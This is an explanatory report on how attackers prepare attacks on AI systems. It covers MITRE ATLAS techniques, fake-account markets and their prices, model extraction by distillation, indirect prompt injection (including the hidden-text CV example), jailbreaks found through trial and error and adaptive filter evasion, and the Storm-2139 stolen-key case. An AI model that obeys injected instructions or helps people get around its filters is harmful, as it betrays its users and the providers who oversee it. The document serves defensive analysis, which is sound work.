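# How attackers prepare attacks on AI systems: fake accounts, adversarial examples and injected instructions

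## What attackers prepare before attacking an AI system

Before attackers can copy a company's language model, or make someone's email assistant act against its owner, they need accounts that give them access to a model and inputs that make it misbehave. Security specialists use the term *resource development* for the stage in which an attacker creates, buys or steals what a later attack will use. This stage matters more to AI model providers than to most companies, because part of it goes through their own sign-up forms and appears in their query logs.

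The term comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE maintains two public catalogues of attacker behaviour, which are ATT&CK for computer networks and ATLAS for AI.

### The two catalogues

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is one way of achieving that goal, and each technique has an entry with known cases, countermeasures and advice on detection. In February 2026, MITRE set up an independent council to support the catalogue's long-term upkeep. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out on October 13, 2026, with 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks. The catalogue is useful mainly because it provides a shared vocabulary. MITRE's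 Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) describes how analysts write their threat reports in ATT&CK terms, testers check a company's detections against the listed techniques, and engineers put countermeasures in place for the threats observed.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, has the same layout. It had grown to sixteen tactics by its July 2026 version, fourteen of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and several banks, with contributions to a phase of work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The same project has begun to write code that lets defenders rehearse attacks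 on their own systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

Each ATLAS technique has a maturity label (Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized), and defenders can filter by it on the site to separate emerging threats from mature ones. But even the "Realized" label doesn't show how often attackers use a technique or how often it works.

### Accounts, keys and resellers

MITRE defines Resource Development (TA0042 in ATT&CK) as techniques by which adversaries create, buy, compromise or steal resources "that can be used to support targeting", such as infrastructure, accounts and capabilities. The ATLAS definition (AML.TA0003) is nearly identical, but its examples also include AI artifacts such as models, datasets and configuration files. It also lists AI Attack Staging as a later phase that the resources can support.

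Both catalogues have a technique called Establish Accounts. The ATT&CK entry, MITRE's *Establish Accounts* (2020), is mostly about building believable online identities that people will trust. A hacking group that MITRE tracks as APT17 made profile pages on Microsoft's TechNet site, filled in the biographies and posted in forum threads to look legitimate. The entry also describes a data-theft campaign in which attackers opened free trial accounts with Salesforce, the business-software company, to register malicious applications there. The ATLAS entry (AML.T0021) is a single sentence and is less about winning trust. It describes adversaries who create accounts with various services to use in targeting, to impersonate a victim or to get the resources they need to stage an attack on a model.

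One account is enough to satisfy that definition, but AI providers worry about large numbers of them. *Account farming* means creating or buying many accounts that look independent but serve one operator. Security researchers call these *Sybil accounts*, and they let the operator get around limits set per account. If a provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day, an operator with 500 accounts can send 500,000 without any account exceeding its limit.

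Attackers can steal or rent access to a model instead of registering accounts. An *API key* is a secret string that lets a program use a model, and the key's owner is billed even when a thief uses it. A *reseller*, or proxy service, sells access to a model through accounts it controls, some of them stolen. Its traffic comes from a mix of accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to detect and block. MITRE added an entry on these services in March 2026, citing what the AI company Anthropic had published about campaigns to copy its model Claude.

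(Not everyone who buys such access wants to attack the model. Some want it to write phishing messages or malicious commands, and then the AI system is the tool and somebody else is the target.)

### Access, adversarial examples and injection payloads

Access is the most familiar resource. Someone who takes the same free trial every month, using a new email address each time, is farming accounts on a small scale.

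An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Spammers do a crude version of this when they misspell words so that a filter misses them but a person can still read them. For a model f and an ordinary input x, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The attacker chooses the limit ε so that a human notices nothing odd. Some attacks don't need this limit, such as those on AI malware scanners, because no human reads the bytes of the files being scanned. Besides inputs that produce a wrong label, MITRE also counts those that cause a missed detection or make a system use as much energy as possible.

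An *injection payload* is the text or other content that carries an instruction for an AI assistant. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV in white type on a white background, asking any software that summarises the applications to rank this one first. The recruiter sees a normal CV. If the recruiter's assistant reads the line and acts on it, the applicant has carried out an *indirect prompt injection* without ever communicating with the assistant directly. This kind of attack places instructions in content that an assistant will read, so that it follows them instead of its user's. Payloads differ from adversarial examples in the failure they cause, because the assistant reads the text correctly but wrongly treats a stranger's text as an instruction to follow.

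### From access to a copy, and from a copy to crafted inputs

How hard it is to make an adversarial example depends on what the attacker knows about the model. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers set during training. The attacker can then use gradient methods to calculate which small change to an input does the most damage. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, like any ordinary customer of a commercial model. MITRE says black-box attacks are generally less effective and need more queries, but require much less access.

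A black-box attacker can get part of the way to white-box access by building a copy. *Model extraction* is the name for copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries. The whole chain, from accounts to a working adversarial example, goes like this:

1. The attacker sends the target model f a large number of inputs x₁, x₂, … and records the answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … Providers count this stage in *exchanges*, an exchange being one request and its answer.
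2. The attacker trains a new model g on those pairs until g(x) is close to f(x) for most inputs. This is the *substitute model*. (MITRE says "proxy model", which has nothing to do with the proxy services that resell access.)
3. The attacker owns g, parameters included, and so has white-box access to it. On g, offline, the attacker looks for a change δ that produces a wrong answer.
4. The attacker sends x + δ to the real target f.

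Step 4 can work because of *transferability*, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transfer is also the weak point of the chain. The copy g imitates the behaviour of the target f but has different parameters, so an example that fools g may not fool f. MITRE says the example should carry over if the substitutes are "close enough" to the target, so much depends on how close they are. An attacker can improve the odds by using several substitutes at once, or by testing a few candidates on the real model and using the results to improve the attack.

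The training in step 2 is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to get a small, cheap model that imitates their own large one. Distillation without the owner's permission is an extraction method. It works particularly well on language models because their answers can be a page of text, which gives the new model far more to learn from than the single label a classifier may return.

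Many attackers who copy a model stop at step 2. MITRE lists other motives for copying, such as using the model without paying for each query, so a provider that catches someone extracting a model may not have caught someone preparing adversarial examples. Attackers can also skip step 1. They may use an off-the-shelf model as the substitute, or train one on data and model files that the victim has published. In either case, policing accounts won't stop them from reaching step 3.

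Injection payloads take fewer steps to prepare because attackers don't need a copy of the model. With access to the model, they can try a prompt, see from the response whether it works, and revise it until it works consistently. They can often do this without touching the victim's application, because many products run on the same few models and share their weaknesses. For example, an attacker can look for a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules) using an ordinary account with the model's provider, then use it on another company's application built on that model. An attacker who also knows what filter the application uses can shape the payload to get past it. This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Attackers can also sometimes use a hijacked AI agent's tools to harvest credentials, which give them further access.

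### Where ATLAS files each step

In the July 2026 version, MITRE lists accounts, prompts and retrieval content (documents written so that a system will fetch them when users ask questions) under Resource Development. It lists adversarial examples under AI Attack Staging, along with the substitute models that attackers use to make them. The table gives the category and maturity label for the main techniques in MITRE's data.

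| What the attacker prepares or does | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens new accounts | Establish Accounts | Resource Development | Realized |
| Buys resold access | AI Service Proxies | Resource Development | Realized |
| Uses stolen logins or keys | Valid Accounts | Initial Access, Privilege Escalation | Realized |
| Copies a model to keep it | Extract AI Model | Exfiltration | Realized |
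| Copies a model to practise on it | Train Proxy via Replication | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| Alters inputs by hand | Manual Modification | AI Attack Staging | Realized |
| Alters inputs using a substitute | Black-Box Transfer | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| Writes malicious prompts | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development | Realized |
| Writes content for retrieval | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development | Demonstrated |

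The boundary between MITRE's staging and Resource Development tactics is hard to defend. MITRE describes staging as using knowledge of the target, and access to it, to tailor an attack. But its entry on prompt crafting, which it places under Resource Development, also describes the attacker using knowledge of the target system. The split seems to follow the kind of AI more than the kind of work. MITRE tags crafting adversarial data under predictive AI, such as classifiers, and crafting prompts under generative and agentic AI.

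Extract AI Model and Train Proxy via Replication describe the same procedure for copying a model, partly in identical sentences. They differ only in whether the attacker wants to steal the model or use the copy to prepare another attack. A provider that sees a flood of queries cannot tell which the attacker intends. This is a good reason to study access and crafted inputs together, however they are classified. They also depend on each other, and providers look for both in the same logs.

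MITRE gives fake accounts and model theft the maturity label Realized. Practising on a replicated model and transferring adversarial examples from it are only labelled Demonstrated. Altering inputs by hand, through trial and error, is also Realized. These labels suggest that real attackers have had more success with manual trial and error than with the full four-step chain.

### What a defender can see

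MITRE states in ATT&CK that the creation of fake accounts "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls", since it happens outside the reach of a company's defences, and that the target will not be able to see much of it. MITRE suggests looking for related stages of the attack instead, such as the phishing email that the fake account eventually sends. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, does not yet link any defences to the ATLAS version of the technique, *Establish Accounts*, because its entry has no artifacts defined.

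That advice suits a bank, because attackers preparing to target it open accounts with LinkedIn or an email provider, where the bank can't see them. When attackers open accounts on the AI model they plan to attack, the model's provider can see the activity, since it processes every sign-up and receives every query in step 1 of the chain. MITRE therefore recommends that defenders simulate an extraction against their own systems and use what they learn to set authentication, rate limits, output restrictions and anomaly monitoring.

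The provider sees less of the attack as it proceeds. Collecting answers is easy to notice because a useful copy takes many exchanges, although a reseller's mixed traffic can hide a lot of them. Once the copy exists, the attacker works offline, and MITRE says that offline staging is difficult to mitigate. The final check against the real model may take only a few queries, or none if the attacker trusts the copy. The provider therefore has its best chance to stop the attack at the beginning, while the attacker is still collecting answers.

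The party that could notice an attacker preparing an injection payload is often someone other than the target. An attacker who tests the payload through an account with the model's provider leaves traces in the provider's logs. The company whose assistant is the target sees nothing until the payload arrives in an inbox or a document store, and even then its users may not see it, since attackers can hide the text. If the attacker tests on a freely downloadable model running on private hardware, neither company has any traces of the preparation.

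## The trade in fake Twitter accounts and the price of sign-up checks

Researchers know what fake accounts cost because they have bought them. The most detailed record comes from Twitter, which let a group of academics buy fake accounts on its service from merchants and helped analyse the purchases. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) describes ten months of buying and what happened when Twitter closed the merchants' accounts all at once. Later studies cover Google accounts and the phone numbers used to verify accounts, with prices up to 2025. AI providers face the same question of how much a sign-up check costs someone who wants hundreds of accounts.

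### 121,027 accounts at about four cents each

The researchers found 27 merchants and, from June 2012 to April 2013, ordered accounts from them every two weeks where they could, usually 1,000 at a time. Merchants filled 140 of the 144 orders, 70% of them within a day. Including replacements for duplicates, the researchers received 121,027 accounts and paid just over $5,000 for them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013).

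Prices ran from 1 to 20 cents an account, with a median of 4 cents. They hardly moved in ten months, and no merchant's price rose by more than 3 cents. The researchers took the steady prices and quick delivery as a sign that Twitter's defences put little pressure on the trade. (Buyers had more to fear from the merchants. One tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times, and somebody logged back into 10% of the accounts after the sale.)

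### What each check adds to the price

A sign-up check makes the merchant supply one more item, such as an email address or a phone number. If the item costs s and the merchant can use it for k accounts, the check adds about s/k to the cost of each account. This added cost falls when a bulk market lowers s or when the platform raises k by letting people reuse the same item.

Of the sign-up checks, email confirmation had the most clearly measured effect on price. Accounts without a confirmed address cost the researchers an average of $30 per thousand, and accounts with one cost $47, a rise of 56%, or 1.7 cents per account. The address itself accounted for only about half a cent, because merchants could buy webmail accounts in bulk for $5 or $6 per thousand. The trouble of answering the confirmation email probably explains the rest. The cost of passing Twitter's check therefore depended on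 the email companies' own sign-up checks. The researchers found that one easy improvement would have been to ask suspicious accounts to confirm their email a second time. Merchants handed over the email password with only 47% of accounts, so buyers of the other 53% couldn't have done this. Merchants sometimes resold the used addresses at a 20% discount.

Twitter required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, when several sign-ups came from the same network address. When merchants faced one, 92% of their registrations failed. Thomas and colleagues conclude that CAPTCHAs prevented that share of fraudulent registrations, which seems too generous, since merchants lost very little when an attempt failed and kept trying until they could fill their orders. Merchants could also pay people to solve the puzzles. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone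 Verified Account Abuse*, slides for a 2014 study of Google accounts, put the price at 70 cents per thousand puzzles, with over 95% accuracy.

Merchants avoided most CAPTCHAs by spreading their sign-ups over many network addresses (IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet). They registered 79% of the purchased accounts from an address that appeared only once in the data. To estimate how many addresses a merchant had, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They took a batch of accounts that one merchant had registered within 24 hours and split it in half by time. They then counted the addresses in the first half (m), in the second half (c) and in both (r):

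N = (m + 1)(c + 1)/(r + 1) − 1

If each half contains 300 addresses and only 5 appear in both, the merchant probably has about 15,100. The largest merchant in the study had 21,800 addresses on a single day, give or take 4,800. The researchers believe these mostly belonged to computers that hackers had taken over. Thomas and colleagues list 15,000 to 30,000 addresses at $250 a month in the Google slides, or one to two cents per address each month.

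Account age works as a check because platforms want stronger evidence before they close an old account, in case it belongs to a real user. Merchants responded by letting accounts age before selling them. The median account had sat unused for 31 days before the researchers bought it, and one merchant's accounts were typically 323 days old. Merchants lose little by waiting unless Twitter suspends the accounts first, and it eventually suspended only 8% of the unused accounts the researchers held.

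Twitter accounts were free, so the study gives no price for a payment card. By the same arithmetic, requiring a card raises the cost of each account by the price of a working card divided by the number of accounts the platform allows per card. Criminals also trade in stolen cards, which keeps that cost down. A card does not reliably tie an account to one person either. The researchers paid merchants under several identities, some of them linked to prepaid cards. Unlike an email address or a CAPTCHA, though, a card lets the platform charge for use after sign-up.

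### How the researchers found the accounts, and how merchants responded

Twitter had usually suspended fake accounts only after they had sent spam, according to Krebs on Security (2013). Thomas and colleagues could recognise them from the sign-up record alone because merchants used software to invent names.

Their classifier reduced each account's name, screen name and email address to a sequence of character types. For example, the screen name MariaLopez4 becomes capital, lower case, capital, lower case, digit. The classifier then looked for text repeated between the fields, such as the whole name if the account belongs to "Maria Lopez". It grouped a merchant's accounts that had the same sequences, the same repetitions and the same email provider, and turned each group of ten or more into a pattern, with limits on the length of each part.

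Many real people have screen names like MariaLopez4, so the researchers also used evidence of how each account had signed up. Registration software tended to skip things that new users do, such as importing contacts or opening the tutorial. It sent varied, fake browser descriptions, but these often began with the same text. It could also be implausibly fast. One merchant's software submitted the form within a second.

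The researchers ran the classifier over a year of registrations and flagged several million accounts. They checked 4,800 by hand and estimated that 99.99% of the flagged accounts were fraudulent. The classifier also matched 95% of the accounts they had bought, though this figure somewhat overstates its accuracy because they had built the patterns from those same purchases. They warned that the classifier would lose accuracy if merchants adapted to it. Several merchants had changed their software around October and January even without the classifier to evade.

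Twitter then suspended the accounts in growing batches. The researchers immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they thought had the most stock. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, Twitter had suspended 90% before delivery. One merchant wrote that "All of the stock got suspended", and a web shop announced that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Yet prices and delivery times barely changed. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54% were already suspended when they arrived.

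List prices understate how much the purge cost buyers. At the median price of 4 cents, a buyer who gets one working account in ten pays 40 cents per working account. Two weeks later, with 46% of accounts working, the same buyer pays just under 9 cents, still about twice the old price. Some merchants offered replacements within 48 hours, and those that honoured the offer bore the loss instead. Email confirmation had added 56% to the cost, while the purge multiplied it by ten, but Twitter would have had to keep catching new accounts at sign-up to keep it that high.

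### Phone numbers, and what happened when they became free

Twitter did not require a phone number at the time. Facebook accounts with a verified number were advertised at $0.45 to $1.50, and those without one at $0.10. Thomas and colleagues say that phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times more, but that figure compares the most expensive Facebook accounts with the cheapest Twitter ones. On Facebook alone, verified accounts were listed at 4.5 to 15 times the price of unverified ones. The researchers did not have permission to test these advertised prices.

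Such a premium can shrink quickly, as it did for Google accounts. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes a ten-month study in which researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a sample of 300,000 more. Merchants charged $85 to $500 per thousand, and Google disabled 68% of the first purchases within a month. Partway through the study, prices across the market fell by 30–40%.

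Merchants had found internet phone services that gave a free number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. They could also reuse the numbers, and Thomas and colleagues calculate that one solved CAPTCHA could support 25 accounts. In terms of s/k, s had fallen to the price of one solved CAPTCHA and k had risen to 25. At 70 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, the phone check added less than a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each account. A verified phone number had become cheaper than an email address. Between October and January, 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled came from this source.

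In January Google blocked these numbers. It also limited other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts in April, only 12% used the internet phone carrier behind 80% of the earlier ones, but merchants had moved some of their business to services the researchers hadn't seen before. Google couldn't block every carrier that merchants used, because nearly all of those carriers served mostly honest customers. The researchers recommend rating phone numbers by their source, and watching merchants' prices for early warning that a check has stopped working.

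A text-message check relies on each phone number belonging to one person. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of disposable phone numbers, describes public websites where anyone can read the texts sent to a shared number. Someone who verifies an account this way pays nothing for the number and can't be identified by it.

### What a text-message check costs now

Researchers at the University of Cambridge now track these prices daily. Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science* that December, describes the index. It records the price of one text-message verification, which is the main ingredient of a fake account but not the only one. The table uses the average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across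 hundreds of online platforms* and multiplies them by 500 to show the cost for a medium-sized operation.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $2,465 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,620 |
| United States | $0.26 | $130 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $50 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $40 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. But those rules protect a platform only if it requires a local number. If it accepts numbers from anywhere, buyers can choose the country with the lowest price. Prices before elections fit this reasoning. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verification rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, where other users can often see the country code. The researchers found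 no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where an account with a foreign number can pass for a local one.

The average price of a verification also varied widely by platform, from 8 cents for Meta and 10 cents for X to $1.02 for WhatsApp. The study's co-leader Jon Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps may cost more because they vet numbers more strictly. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card by selling verifications for the most popular apps, then sell the same number cheaply for everything else. A small company that adds a phone check may therefore get less protection than the price of a SIM card suggests.

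These are asking prices, which COTSI weights by how many verifications the vendors claim to have in stock, and they don't account for failed verifications. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a buyer has to pay for failed attempts, a 10-cent verification costs 48 cents per success at the first rate and about 11 cents at the second. Much of the difference in success rates comes from the type of number, since platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, but numbers from ordinary SIM cards look like any other customer's.

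Governments can also raise the price by restricting supply. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms (banks of SIM cards that verify accounts in bulk). Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. Vendors operating from Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries.

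### Cost per unit of abuse

The price of an account matters to an attacker only in relation to what the account does before the platform bans it:

C = P / Y

An attacker's cost per unit of abuse is the price of a working account divided by the number of units (spam messages, fake votes, stolen answers) the account produces before the platform bans it. Doubling the price has the same effect on this cost as halving the number of units, so the better defence is to target whichever of the two the platform can change by the larger factor.

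Suppose a spammer buys accounts at 4 cents each, and each account sends 100 messages a day for ten days. A thousand messages then cost 4 cents. If email confirmation raises the account price by 56%, they cost about 6 cents. If the platform instead adds a US phone check at 26 cents, they cost 30 cents. If it skips both checks but bans each account after one day, the account sends only 100 messages, and a thousand messages cost 40 cents, more than with the phone check.

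Suppose the buyer wants votes in an online poll, one per account, and casts each vote within an hour of signing up. Cutting the account's life from ten days to one leaves the price of a vote at 4 cents, because Y is 1 either way. The phone check raises it to 30 cents. Catching accounts faster helps only if the platform bans the account before it votes or cancels the vote afterwards.

Raising C stops the abuse only when C exceeds what a unit is worth to the attacker. On Twitter, C was far below that value. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the 27 merchants earned a total of $127,000 to $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, while spam and fake antivirus schemes, the kinds of business such accounts served, brought in tens of millions. A spammer with such margins can easily absorb a 56% rise in the price of accounts.

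### Where AI providers differ from Twitter

AI accounts are already part of this trade, and COTSI names OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that the company no longer requires a phone number to open an account, but does for a user's first API key. Applying the Twitter formula to such accounts would be a mistake, though, because posting on Twitter was free and using a model through an API usually isn't. If q is the fee per query and Y counts queries, the cost per answer becomes:

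C = P / Y + q

Suppose an operator wants a million answers at 1 cent each and spreads the queries over 500 accounts that cost 30 cents each. The queries cost $10,000 and the accounts $150, for a total of $10,150. If the provider bans accounts ten times faster, the operator needs 5,000 of them, but the total rises only 13%, to $11,500. The same change in the spam example multiplied the cost by ten. A sign-up check that doubled the price of an account would add just $150 to the original total. With free trials, q is zero for the user and the original formula applies again, except that the provider pays for the computing behind every answer.

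One AI account can also yield far more than a Twitter account. A spam message is worth a fraction of a cent and disappears when the platform removes it, but an operator who collects answers to train another model keeps them after the ban. For this kind of abuse, the provider has to measure how much an account has collected as well as how long it has lasted, because a fast account may have gathered answers worth many times its price before anyone reviews it. The operator's main expense is then the fee per query, unless the queries go through a stolen API key.

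## Stolen keys and resold access to AI models

Security specialists use the term *LLMjacking* for hijacking large language models by stealing API keys, as Hackread describes it in *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*. In the earlier example of a million answers at 1 cent each, the key's owner, not the thief, would pay the $10,000 in query fees.

Thieves can also resell this access. Microsoft has described one such business in detail in a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Resellers in China run a larger trade in access to American models through pooled accounts. US officials accuse Chinese AI companies of using this trade to copy the models, though most of its customers probably just want to use them.

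### Storm-2139

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure. In late July 2024, it discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. Its investigators found that the keys were stolen, and in December Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. These details come from Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) and a blog post published the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), so they give only Microsoft's side.

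Microsoft divides the group into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote a program with a simple screen for typing image descriptions, and a *reverse proxy*, a server that passes messages between users and the service behind it. Together these tools sent the user's request to Azure under a stolen key and returned the image, so users didn't need to write code. The providers adapted the tools and sold access to them, often at several price levels, with instructions for making prohibited images. The users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. But three of the seven users in the complaint don't seem to have made anything prohibited, and may just have wanted cheap access.

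Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys. Its blog post says members collected them from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code that they publish, and thieves write software to search for such keys. The complaint also mentions data breaches as a possible source. An Azure key is a random string of 52 characters, so nobody is likely to guess one. But Azure treats anyone who presents a valid key as the customer.

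The stolen access also helped the group prepare further attacks. The group's software showed users when Azure's filter had rejected a prompt, and was meant to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer. According to Microsoft, this let the group find ways around the filters. Attackers can do the same trial and error through an ordinary account, but in this case Microsoft's customers paid for every attempt.

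Microsoft noticed the theft because filters flagged the thieves' requests. If the thieves had asked only for ordinary text, the filters would not have flagged them, and the first sign of the theft might have been unexpected charges on a customer's bill.

### What the court ordered, and what stopped the thefts

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Law360 reported the seizure order on January 10, 2025, on its page for *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). After the court unsealed the filings, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members, and others posted the lawyers' names and photographs online.

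In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was also preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

The lawsuit exposed the sellers and took away some of their infrastructure, but Microsoft had already cut off the stolen keys by cancelling and replacing them. It says the misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. It also expects the group to start again if the group gets new keys, which might not be for Azure. One defendant had built a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, apparently with stolen Google keys. *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*, published by teiss, also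 lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among the apparent targets.

### Who pays for LLMjacking

The customers whose keys the group stole, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, were the first to lose money. Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew they were draining these customers' balances and wanted to avoid paying for the service themselves. A thief with a valid key looks like one of the customer's own users, and Microsoft's standard agreement makes customers responsible for their users' violations.

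Microsoft gives no total for what its customers lost. It claims more than $5,000 in losses of its own, but only because the law it is suing under sets that minimum. It also alleges at least 2,500 acts of circumvention and asks for $200 to $2,500 for each if it doesn't claim its actual losses. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, but these damages are set by law and have little to do with what anyone was billed. One person who emailed the lawyers claimed that a single proxy had over 3,500 users and that the group might have stolen millions from Azure. Microsoft published the email without confirming the figures, and the lawyers were also receiving emails from people who wanted to blame somebody else.

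Microsoft lost money too. Its staff and lawyers spent months on the investigation.

### China's transfer stations

Chinese users call a reseller of access to AI models a *transfer station* (中转站). *"AI Transfer Stations": Guard Against the Risks* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes it as an intermediary between users and AI companies that combines many companies' models in one service. Users can pay by the usual Chinese methods and reach foreign models they could not otherwise use.

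Many people have a reason to want resold access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and people in China, Russia and Iran can't reach OpenAI's API directly. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that the buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and that the stations reselling access operate openly on shopping and messaging apps. Some charge as little as 10% of Anthropic's official price. Qian also notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and implies that many of those users were really in China.

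Not every station is illicit. Yang (2026), in *How to Identify a Reliable "AI Transfer Station"*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes a China Mobile specialist, Ji Yan, who divides them into three types. Large cloud companies run the safest ones, under licence. Other businesses buy access from AI companies in bulk and resell it legally at a profit. The black-market stations split shared accounts among many buyers or reverse-engineer the websites of foreign models. (Ji recommends China Mobile's own platform, so he has an interest in making small competitors look risky.)

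Shared accounts could explain much of the discount without any theft. Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API. The provider can afford this because most subscribers use only a small part of their allowance. A reseller who splits the whole allowance among ten customers can charge each of them $25 for $200 worth of use and make $50 a month.

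According to Yang's article, some black-market stations also make money by passing off a small model as an expensive one, and others collect advance payments and disappear. Xinhua reports that some sell their customers' prompts and answers to AI companies for training. Qian says more cautiously that these logs may have become a commodity. Neither gives figures.

If the trade in logs is real, someone who wants to copy a model could buy logs instead of querying the model themselves. Each log pairs prompts x with the model's answers f(x), which can be used to train a substitute. The model's provider would see no suspicious prompts, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. The buyer couldn't choose the prompts, though, so the logs would be less useful for copying a particular skill.

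The Chinese and American governments have treated transfer stations as a security problem for different reasons. Qian wrote in 2026 that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to keep developers away from American models. By June, Xinhua was warning readers that the stations could leak state secrets abroad or hide malicious code, and telling them how to report suspicious ones to state security. American officials worried about what Chinese companies were taking from American models.

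### The routes in the September 2026 advisory

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China about third-party routers and resellers, services that pass customers' requests on to its models. Anthropic published its own findings eleven days later. The White House responded in April with a memorandum by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, which Axios covers in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare quotes the memorandum's claim that foreign entities were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection while they copied American models. The White House promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and, according to ASIS International, explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found the measures underwhelming.

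The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI followed on September 8 with a joint advisory on the copying, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which WaterISAC lists as AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024.

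The simplest route they describe is the provider's own API. The Next Web, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, adds that the operators created fraudulent accounts and used single accounts from many addresses. The provider has the most information about who is using the model on this route, because it handles sign-up and payment itself. It has less when requests come through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's, that sells the same model to its own customers, because the platform knows who the customer is and the provider may not.

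Aggregators, which offer models from many companies through one account, hide more about who sent a request. Many developers use them for convenience. The agencies say the aggregators in these campaigns automatically obscured users' metadata, the details attached to a request that might show where it came from. The model's developer can see that a request came from the aggregator but not who wrote it. Transfer stations obscure users in much the same way and also get around regional restrictions.

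The Chinese companies also made the copying cheaper by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work across them. Transfer stations get their discount in the same way, but here the buyers all work for the same company.

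A central system connected these routes and chose among them partly on price. If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. A company that bans a group of accounts may therefore think it has stopped the suspicious traffic when the same requests are still reaching its model through a cloud platform. Unless the platform shares what it sees, the company can't easily tell whether a customer has given up or changed routes.

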